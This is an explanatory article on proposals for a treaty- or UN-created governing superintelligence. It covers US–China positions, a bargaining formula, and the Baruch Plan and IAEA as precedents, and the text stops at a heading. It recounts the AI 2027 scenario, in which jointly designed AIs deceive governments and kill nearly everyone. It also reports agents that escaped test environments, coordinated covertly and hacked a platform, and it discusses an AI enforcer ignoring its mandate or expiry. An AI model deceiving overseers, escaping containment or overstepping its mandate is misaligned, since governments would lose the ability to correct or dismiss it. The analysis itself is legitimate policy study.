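# Creating a governing superintelligence by international treaty or United Nations mandate

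## What it means for states to create a governing AI

Creating a governing superintelligence by treaty or United Nations mandate would mean that states agree to give an artificial intelligence authority over themselves, and that a legal text sets out what it may decide and for how long. An AI could also come to run world affairs if a company or a single state built it and ruled through it, or if it took power against its makers' wishes. Under the treaty route, its authority would instead come from the consent of governments, given before anyone switched it on.

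A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard. In a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), AGI is defined as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, at lower cost. A governing AI is a superintelligence with authority to make or enforce decisions that bind states; some writers call it a steward. The charter is the treaty or UN resolution that creates this authority. The mandate is the set of powers the charter grants, with their purpose and duration.

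Authority is the important word in these definitions. A system that drafts budgets for ministers to accept or reject is an adviser, however clever, as long as the ministers can really refuse. They can lose that ability without anyone deciding that they should. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario about a race to superintelligence, the leading American AI still needs human permission for high-level decisions in 2028, but officials almost always approve its recommendations, so for most purposes it rules even though no law has made it a ruler.

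### Three kinds of agreement

People use "AI treaty" for three quite different things.

A prohibition treaty stops or limits the building of advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft that would set a worldwide limit on computing power for advanced AI. Signatories would also prepare emergency response plans, protect whistleblowers, promise to avoid an arms race and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the rules. If such a treaty works, superintelligence is not built, so nobody has to decide what it should govern.

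Under a joint-development treaty, governments build the AI together. Forethought's draft treaty is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States and eight other founding members would fund a single project, hire companies to do the work and ban frontier training runs outside it. Under the bargain described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the other countries would get real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States ran the project day to day. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the datacentres. The project would eventually build superintelligence, but a board of human governors would tell the system what to do.

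A governing charter reverses that last relation, so that the system tells governments what to do. Suppose two states disagree over whether one of them may run a datacentre. In a joint project, delegates would argue and vote on the question. Under a charter, the AI would settle the dispute or enforce the settlement, and both states would have bound themselves beforehand to comply. Only this kind of agreement creates a governing AI. The other two matter mainly because they contain most of the draft text that a charter could borrow.

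The three are hard to separate, though, especially joint development and a charter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why. Whoever builds the first AGI has to choose its model specification, the written statement of values and rules that developers train an AI to follow. The most obvious arrangement lets the project's board decide whenever the specification is unclear or needs changing, so the board controls the system and its successors. If AI then speeds up AI research enough (an "intelligence explosion"), AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains an advantage so large that it could dominate every other power. The project then decides what happens next, including whether to give any power back.

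Forethought calls the result a de facto world government. It does not estimate how likely this is, because that depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated progress will be, which is unknown. But if the argument is even roughly right, a state that joins a shared AGI project may be signing something close to a world government's charter, without the clauses it should contain. Forethought's draft treaty partly allows for this by being explicitly interim. Definitive arrangements are due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, on the theory that people will design a world government better after more thought and with AGI's help.

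### Where the idea comes from

*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought the machine version might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. He left open who would authorise it. A singleton might grow out of a technological lead, or out of a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another. It might also gain broad support gradually, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

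In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the parties that might build superintelligence should collaborate, because rivalry leaves less time for safety work and makes conflict more likely, and because a shared effort would probably spread the benefits more widely. He proposed the common principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. The book also considers a singleton that rival powers form by treaty after advanced AI has arrived, but it doesn't include a draft of such a treaty.

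In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was far more specific about the machine. He imagined a system about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while people worked out how to build something better. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against rewriting its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, develops the idea further and includes permanently preventing greater machine intelligence, as well as delaying it, among the system's possible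 purposes.

Goertzel half agreed with the complaint that an AI Nanny would need a world government. He thought that either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He found both conceivable but did not elaborate on the second. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully "friendly" AI. If so, the Nanny would gain much less time than Goertzel hoped, because its builders would first have to solve most of those problems.

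Elias Carayannis and John Draper, writing from peace studies, proposed a Universal Global Peace Treaty to restrain a superintelligence that might wage war for a state or for itself. Under the treaty, developed by a group of academics and peacebuilders, states would renounce war with each other, including war with AI, and take complaints to the UN. A companion convention would ban AGI and superintelligence weapons. Carayannis and Draper hoped that a superintelligence would read the treaty as evidence of what humanity wants, and they suggested that researchers study whether to let a newly created one sign it. The states that ratify the treaty would keep their authority rather than hand it to the AI, which would be something like a fellow party to the treaty, or at least a reader of it.

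The clearest picture of a governing AI created by treaty comes from a fictional scenario, AI 2027. In its 2029 chapter, the United States and China agree to end an arms build-up by replacing their rival AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. The two AIs design it together, and its official purpose is the flourishing of both countries and everyone else. International monitors watch as the United States replaces its old chips. The two governments authorise the plan, with no mention of a UN vote, but the idea comes from the AIs, and the deal is a sham. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both AIs and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

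A later story written with the same team, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, has a milder ending. In it, an AI called Consensus-1 enforces an AI arms control treaty between the United States, China and a handful of other states. It also enforces a secret bargain that reserves three-quarters of outer space for two misaligned AIs. Neither story is evidence that a real charter would go this way, but both illustrate a specific weakness, which is that governments might sign a text while the AIs they are trying to bind design the system that carries it out.

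How states would authorise a governing AI is the least developed part of this literature. Carayannis and Draper suggest a ratification threshold of forty UN member states for their treaty, but the treaty gives no power to an AI. Writers who do imagine an AI with power say little about who would vote for it.

### The UN organs and the life of a treaty

Three organs of the United Nations would matter most to a charter. The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A substantive resolution needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Council can impose binding measures to keep or restore peace. The General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote. It can adopt the text of a treaty and open it for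 signature, but outside the UN's internal business, such as the budget, its resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General, carries out what the other organs decide and may not take instructions from any government.

States first negotiate a treaty and adopt its text. They then sign it, which usually signals an intention to join and obliges them not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state becomes bound only if it ratifies the treaty, following the procedure in its own law; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. The treaty enters into force once enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it, and it binds only those that have accepted it. Many treaties let a party withdraw; the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for instance, requires three months' notice.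 If a superintelligence enforces the treaty, however, a state that gives notice might not be able to leave.

### The case for and against

One argument for a charter is that states racing to build superintelligence have reason to skimp on safety and to fear each other's success. Bostrom counted arms races among the problems that may have no solution while there are many independent powers at the top level. He also worried that one state or small group would gain a decisive lead and use it against everyone else, and he thought a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly. A charter would let states set the terms while they still had bargaining power. Each would keep some share in control of the system, and a state that trusted the system to restrain its rivals would have much less reason to race.

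Shared control has a further attraction if Forethought is right that the first AGI project could end up as a world government anyway. If several governments hold real power over the project, the others can resist when one turns authoritarian. A treaty-bound AI might also reduce the need for trust between states. In a non-fiction aside, AI 2027 describes two states that gradually replace their own AIs with a jointly designed one. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as its adversary. The aside makes the very large assumption that someone has already solved alignment for superintelligence, meaning that its builders can make it reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits they set.

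But there would be only one such authority. When a state goes bad today, others can outcompete it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and better-run societies can serve as an example. Bostrom pointed out that a bad singleton would face none of these checks, and that any singleton, once formed, might be stable forever.

An expiry date, such as Goertzel's 200 years or Forethought's interim period, would limit a governing AI's rule only if the system were built to honour it. Courts, soldiers and voters can enforce a president's term limit, but a governing AI would be stronger than all of them. The safeguard therefore depends on the AI being aligned, even though it is meant to protect people if the AI is not. Goertzel came close to conceding this. He wanted his AI Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it had misread its goals, but granted that it might misread that instruction too.

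Consent from governments is also weaker than it sounds, because many of them do not answer to their people. Forethought takes this as a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to a body of all countries. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the army, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a shared project. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people widens representation by eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only about one or two more. This assumes that every tenfold increase is equally valuable, which the billions left out have no reason to accept. Forethought calls its list of founding members "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one. A UN charter would include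 those people's governments, but it would require more concessions to authoritarian states and risk deadlock in the Security Council.

How to weigh these arguments depends a good deal on what one expects to happen without a charter. Someone who thinks the race will probably end with one company or state in command may prefer a charter despite its risks. Someone who expects several powers to stay roughly level has much less reason to create a single authority.

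As of December 2026, no government has proposed giving an AI authority over states, and superintelligence in the sense defined above does not exist. The draft treaties on superintelligence come from researchers and campaigners, and most would either forbid it or have governments build it together.

Anyone who wanted to turn the idea into law would face these tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Persuade the United States and China, the leading AI powers, to take part, with the early attempts at international control of nuclear energy as a guide.
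2. Choose a forum and a legal instrument. This includes working out whether the Security Council could act under Chapter VII, and how far the UN's experience of governing territories carries over.
3. Set the scope and limits of the mandate.
4. Set the voting rules.
5. Agree on the values the AI must follow.
6. Negotiate and ratify the text before the technology arrives.
7. Deal with holdouts, the states that refuse to join or later leave.
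8. Check the finished system, and decide whether to switch it on.

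## Why the leading AI powers would or would not accept it

A charter would need the support of both the United States and China, which lead in AI and can each veto a Security Council resolution. Neither has stated a position on a governing AI. The best available evidence of how they would respond is their reaction to much weaker proposals, such as binding safety rules and UN oversight.

### What governments told the United Nations

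President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also argued that whoever masters the technology first wins (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Kratsios had already objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control" at a summit in New Delhi in February (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June the State Department instead offered other countries partnerships among free-market economies, under the name "innovation sovereignty"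 (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

A government that won't let a human bureaucracy oversee its AI industry is unlikely to submit to an AI itself. But this is one administration's policy, and a bad enough accident or a new president could change it.

China speaks much more favorably of "global governance". Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

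Under these plans, governments would cooperate, with China near the centre, and no machine would have authority. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked developers to keep AI under human control. But China's support for cooperation has not extended to binding limits. Before the 2026 General Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States supported them, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

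Russia objected to using the Security Council as the forum for AI. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominate the Council and might use it to entrench their lead in AI, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (RAPSI) reported in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He wanted states to handle the subject by consensus in specialised bodies. He also said that each state decides the specific forms of human control, such as limits on where and how long a system operates and the ability to switch it off in time. A governing AI would take many of those choices away from states, and Russia, too, could veto a Security Council mandate for one.

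France came closest to asking for a global authority. Its foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a mechanism for global AI governance, while Britain's foreign secretary stressed safety, company transparency and preparation for accidents (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Even under the French proposal, governments would write the rules and supervise the AI systems.

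### The US–China dialogue and human control

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping established a regular dialogue on AI and promised a direct channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official texts. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading because the talks cover AI in general, all of which Trump has taken to calling "super intelligence".

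The U.S.-China channel on AI is still limited. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthrough, although some analysts valued the working-level contacts.

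In November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. The agreement extends an understanding of November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

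The Shenzhen norm is hard to reconcile with a governing AI that enforces its own decisions. Suppose the AI orders a state to close a secret datacentre and the state refuses. Someone may have to disable the site by force, and the norm requires a human to take part in that decision. The norm has no effect if that person always approves, but if they can refuse, the AI is only an adviser on the matters where authority counts most.

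A weaker charter could respect the norm by having the AI establish facts and rule on disputes while national forces carry out the rulings. The two strongest states would then have to enforce judgments against themselves, which is roughly the problem that made an AI enforcer attractive. The Shenzhen agreement covers only military decisions, so it wouldn't stop an AI from allocating permits for computing power, for example. But it is the most specific agreement the two leaders have reportedly reached on the authority of AI, and it suggests they are less likely to accept a charter.

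### What the developers want

The companies most likely to build a governing AI have asked for more international oversight than their own government wants. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that "governments accountable to the people they serve" must help shape them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also proposed common tests for dangerous models and systems that let states verify one another's commitments. A charter would need such verification, but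 a prohibition treaty would need it too.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A loose reading of "human control" could include an AI that governments appoint and can dismiss, but not one they can't dismiss.

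This means a charter's supporters would start without an obvious builder. But none of it binds the companies, and a government that wanted a governing AI could order one or build its own.

### The choice as a formula

Public positions can be bargaining positions, so it helps to ask what a state would gain by joining. A state that is deciding whether to join compares the charter with the race it would otherwise run. Let *p* be its probability of winning the race, *W* the value it puts on winning and *L* the value of losing to its rival. Let *q* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, such as a war or an AI that nobody controls, and *r* the probability of catastrophe under the charter. Finally, *S* is the value of the state's position under a charter that works. If catastrophe is worth 0, the state joins when

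(1 − r)S > (1 − q)[pW + (1 − p)L]

Take W = 100, L = 10, S = 70 and r = 0.05. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The charter is then worth 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 to either state, and the race is worth the following:

| State | p | q | Charter | Race | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.7 | 0.20 | 66.5 | 58.4 | Joins |
| Leader | 0.7 | 0.05 | 66.5 | 69.35 | Refuses |
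| Follower | 0.2 | 0.05 | 66.5 | 26.6 | Joins |

The leader should join if it puts *q*, the danger of racing, above about 0.09. Two governments that agree about everything else should therefore decide differently if one puts the danger at one in five and the other at one in twenty. Much of the disagreement over a charter is about the size of *q*. Amodei told the Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly, while Roytburg reports that Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax".

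The follower has a much easier decision, which loosely fits the pattern at the UN, where the country with less computing power asked for shared governance and the country with more refused it. But in 1946 the Soviet Union, though far behind in nuclear technology, refused an American plan for international control. A follower also refuses if it expects the agreement to freeze its inferior position, which means a low *S* in the formula.

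Whether a power accepts can also depend on the charter's terms. In the second row, the leader wants *S* to be at least 73, while the follower would accept 28. A charter worth 75 to the leader and 65 to the follower would satisfy both, and its total value would be the same as that of a charter worth 70 to each. A power that seems to reject a charter in principle may therefore want a larger share.

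The formula treats the probabilities as fixed, although racing faster probably raises both *p* and *q*. It leaves out any third option, such as building no superintelligence, and any third state. It also assumes that the winner of a race controls what it has built and that each side judges its chances correctly. If both governments believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, which can't be true of both, they will both refuse at *q* = 0.05.

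### What would make a leader join

The most general reason to accept is insurance, since a state that is probably ahead might still lose a race to superintelligence, and the loss could be permanent. How much this should worry the United States depends on the size of its lead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI datacentres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That comparison covers only two sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, compares countries, and found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset as of March 2025 and China had about 15 percent.

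Bessent thinks China's home-grown chips are "probably many years behind". All this suggests a high *p* for the United States, and so a weak case for insurance. But if a spy stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, the United States would lose much of its lead, and a better training method could make up for fewer chips.

The philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought has set out reasons the United States might join a shared AGI project, and some of them also apply to a charter. One is sharing the cost of frontier AI, which is becoming enormous. This reason is probably minor here, because the United States could share the cost with its allies without giving an AI authority over itself. And a government that expects to control a technology worth more than the rest of the economy will not give it up to save money on building it.

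Chip supply is a stronger source of leverage. American companies depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands, chip factories in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If those governments acted together, they could make supplies conditional on a share in the project. This works better for MacAskill's coalition of democracies than for a charter that includes China, because the governments with the most leverage over the United States are its friends, and they may not want to use it on China's behalf.

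China has some leverage of its own. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore shipments to levels it considered appropriate, ABC News reports. The United States puts pressure on China with chip controls, which it tightened again in the week of the Shenzhen summit. But such pressure weakens with repeated use. According to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

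Fear of sabotage might persuade a leader to accept the charter when nothing above would. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would spy on the project and then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs. If that failed, they might physically attack its datacentres. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If such threats cut the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, the race at q = 0.05 is worth only 52.25 to it, and the charter becomes the better choice.

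This works only if the threat is credible. Rivals must be able to see how close a project is to superintelligence and reach the machines it runs on, but a leader can hide its progress or disperse and harden its datacentres. Attacks could also start a war. If deterrence held, the two sides might prefer to live with it, as they have with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend deterrence as a strategy in its own right and don't propose to end the standoff by giving an AI authority over both sides. A state that wanted to escape the standoff could also choose a prohibition on building superintelligence, which would remove the reason for sabotage without requiring anyone to trust a machine.

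### What would make it refuse

Most of what the administration has said amounts to an argument for keeping a large lead. Bessent called the lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and in the same interview he praised the agreement on human involvement. These positions are compatible, because states can agree to keep humans involved while each competes for the lead.

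Distrust of the AI raises *r*. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. After this, a government may well hesitate to put a far more capable system above itself. But the incident is also a reason to fear the race, since racing companies would build the same kind of system with less care. If the incident raises both *q* and *r* to 0.2, the leader compares 56 under the charter with 58.4 in the race and refuses the charter. Evidence of danger favours a charter only if the charter would make the AI safer than the race would; otherwise it favours not building the AI at all.

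The leader might also refuse because it fears cheating. It could sign and stop its own project, only for its rival to continue in secret and win. If the leader thinks the chance of this is *c*, and that it would then get only *L*, the charter is worth (1 − r)[(1 − c)S + cL]. With q = 0.2, where the leader would otherwise join, a *c* of about 0.14 is enough to make it refuse. A suspicion of one in seven would be reasonable between these two governments, which had trouble agreeing on what they meant even at their friendly Beijing summit in May. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two official accounts and finds that both claimed stability but used the word differently.

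Domestic politics makes refusal even easier. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty. The Republican losses in November's midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) might help a modest safety agreement, but there is little reason to think either party would vote to put an AI above Congress. In China, the constitution gives the Communist Party the leading role, and a charter would create an authority that the Party did not lead. In both countries, the people who would sign the charter would lose power. A charter could be good for a nation but bad for its rulers, and the formula can't show this because it treats a state as one person with one set of interests.

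### The commitment problem

The fear of cheating is an example of a more general problem, which the political scientist James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it, Fearon argues, is that they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping it.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. Each expects 40 from war, so both would be better off with an even split. Now suppose that one state will be stronger next year, with a 90 percent chance of winning. It will then expect 80 from war and refuse to settle for less, which leaves its rival with 20 at most. The rival would do better to fight now, when it can expect 40. The rising state would gladly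 promise to keep to the even split, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was strong.

Superintelligence would cause an extreme shift in power toward the country that built it first. The United States could promise to share the benefits, and might mean it, but after building it first it would have no need to keep its word. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the American project early, and the United States has the same reason to fear a Chinese breakthrough.

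An AI enforcer could let governments make credible promises that they cannot make today, if it were aligned, outside either government's control, and already in place when the balance of power shifted.

The difficulty returns while the two states are building the enforcer, because each can continue a secret project or make the shared system secretly loyal to itself. The gradual replacement imagined in AI 2027 would help, but the states would still have to rely on human institutions for enforcement during the last steps, which matter most.

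The enforcer also creates a new commitment problem. Once it is stronger than every state, states have the same reason to doubt its promise to stay within its mandate as Fearon's rival had to doubt a government's promise. But while a government cannot show what it will want in ten years, an AI's builders choose how to train it, and both sides could in principle inspect the result. If inspection could reliably show what a system will do once nobody can stop it, an AI enforcer would largely solve the commitment problem. Otherwise, the charter would replace doubts about the rival government with doubts about the AI, and some governments may reasonably prefer to deal with a rival they know.

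A charter that solved the problem would also be harder to negotiate. Fearon later argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because they will live with its terms for longer. An agreement enforced by a superintelligence could last indefinitely, so each side would have a strong reason to hold out for a better share, and the race would continue while they negotiated.

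## The Baruch Plan and the IAEA as precedents

In 1946 the United States was the only state with atomic weapons. That year it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy, the most powerful technology of its day, under an international authority. No later offer comes as close to what a charter would require of the leading AI powers. The plan failed within a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, received much smaller powers.

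### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on atomic energy. The committee passed the job to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The best-known scientist among them was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the resulting policy in March.

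The consultants thought inspection alone would not work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at the owner's intentions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. States would keep safer work, such as power generation, under its licence. Violations would then be much easier to detect, because a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

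The consultants also planned for the arrangement breaking down. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if every state seized the plants on its own soil.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

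The United States would give up its bombs last, once the control system was working, but one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then abandon the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go ahead.

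Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge and to have the sole right to study atomic explosives, because he thought it could not recognise misuse otherwise. A governing AI would need to keep its lead even more, since its legal authority would mean little if a rival system overtook it. Its charter would therefore have to let it keep improving or stop everyone else from improving their own systems.

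The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before it had any assurance about the Soviet programme.

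In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This was still a defeat, because the proposal went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why it failed, and whether anyone meant it

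Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. One was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. This was a real concern because American planners in the late 1940s had so little intelligence on the Soviet Union that they struggled to choose targets there. Stalin was also set on building a bomb and opposed to foreign inspectors.

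Another cause was American overconfidence. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they needed only four. He based his estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of output. In terms of the formula for joining a charter, Groves greatly overestimated *p*, the leader's chance of winning, and the secrecy of his uranium programme made it hard for anyone to correct him. Today's confidence in America's lead in chips is the same sort of judgment, though it may be better founded.

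The consultants seem to have been sincere, and Truman was interested at first. Baruch was at best weakly committed, since he believed that a failure to agree would leave the United States ahead for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the United States was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme. Soviet documents in the collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. So even a formal American or Chinese proposal for a charter would be weak evidence of willingness to accept one. What each side offered to give up first would be stronger evidence.

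Much of the argument in 1946 concerned the veto, which Wallace and others thought was beside the point. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could choose whether to go to war, regardless of the voting rules. A governing AI, however, might be able to punish a great power without any state's help, in which case a veto over the AI's actions could be one of the few protections a state had left.

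All this comes from a single episode, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They suggest that drastic differences might have, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status or equal military power on both sides.

### The agency that came instead

President Eisenhower revived the subject in December 1953 with a more modest proposal, under which governments would contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. The Soviet Union wanted a promise first that nobody would use atomic weapons, so the United States began drafting the agency's statute with its allies. The Soviets later joined the talks, and in 1956 twelve states revised the text. India objected that safeguards would burden countries that needed nuclear assistance but not those with nuclear weapons. A conference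 of 81 states approved the Statute that October, and it entered into force in July 1957.

The Statute gives the agency a mandate to promote nuclear energy and to check that states do not divert the help they receive to military use. If a state breaks the rules, the agency can cut off assistance, ask for its material back and suspend the state's membership privileges. It can't force its way into a plant or close one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says that the agency ultimately provides information on which the Security Council and member states may act.

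The Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, including whether a state has failed to comply, though the budget needs two-thirds. The Board reports non-compliance to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Statute thus settled Baruch's dispute over the veto by letting a majority find a violation while leaving any permanent member able to block the punishment.

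### How an inspection works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 greatly enlarged the agency's work. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. An inspection then depends on the state's cooperation almost throughout:

1. The state negotiates a safeguards agreement with the agency. Without one, the inspectors have no right to enter.
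2. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and keeps accounts. The agency begins from this declaration.
3. Inspectors check the design, install cameras and seals, and visit to weigh and sample the material. The state can reject individual inspectors, and it controls their entry at the border.
4. The agency compares the accounts with its measurements.
5. If something doesn't fit, the agency asks for an explanation or wider access. States that have accepted an Additional Protocol must open more places at short notice. The agency may also seek a special inspection when, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, its information is insufficient for its task. The Board can call a visit urgent, but the state still has to open the gate.
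6. The Director General reports to the Board, which decides whether to involve the Security Council.

The comparison of accounts and measurements rests on simple arithmetic. If a plant begins with *B* kilograms of material, receives *I*, ships out *O* and ends with *E*, the missing amount is

M = B + I − O − E

A plant that begins with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 30 should end with 110. If inspectors measure 108, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the two-kilogram gap.

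### Iraq

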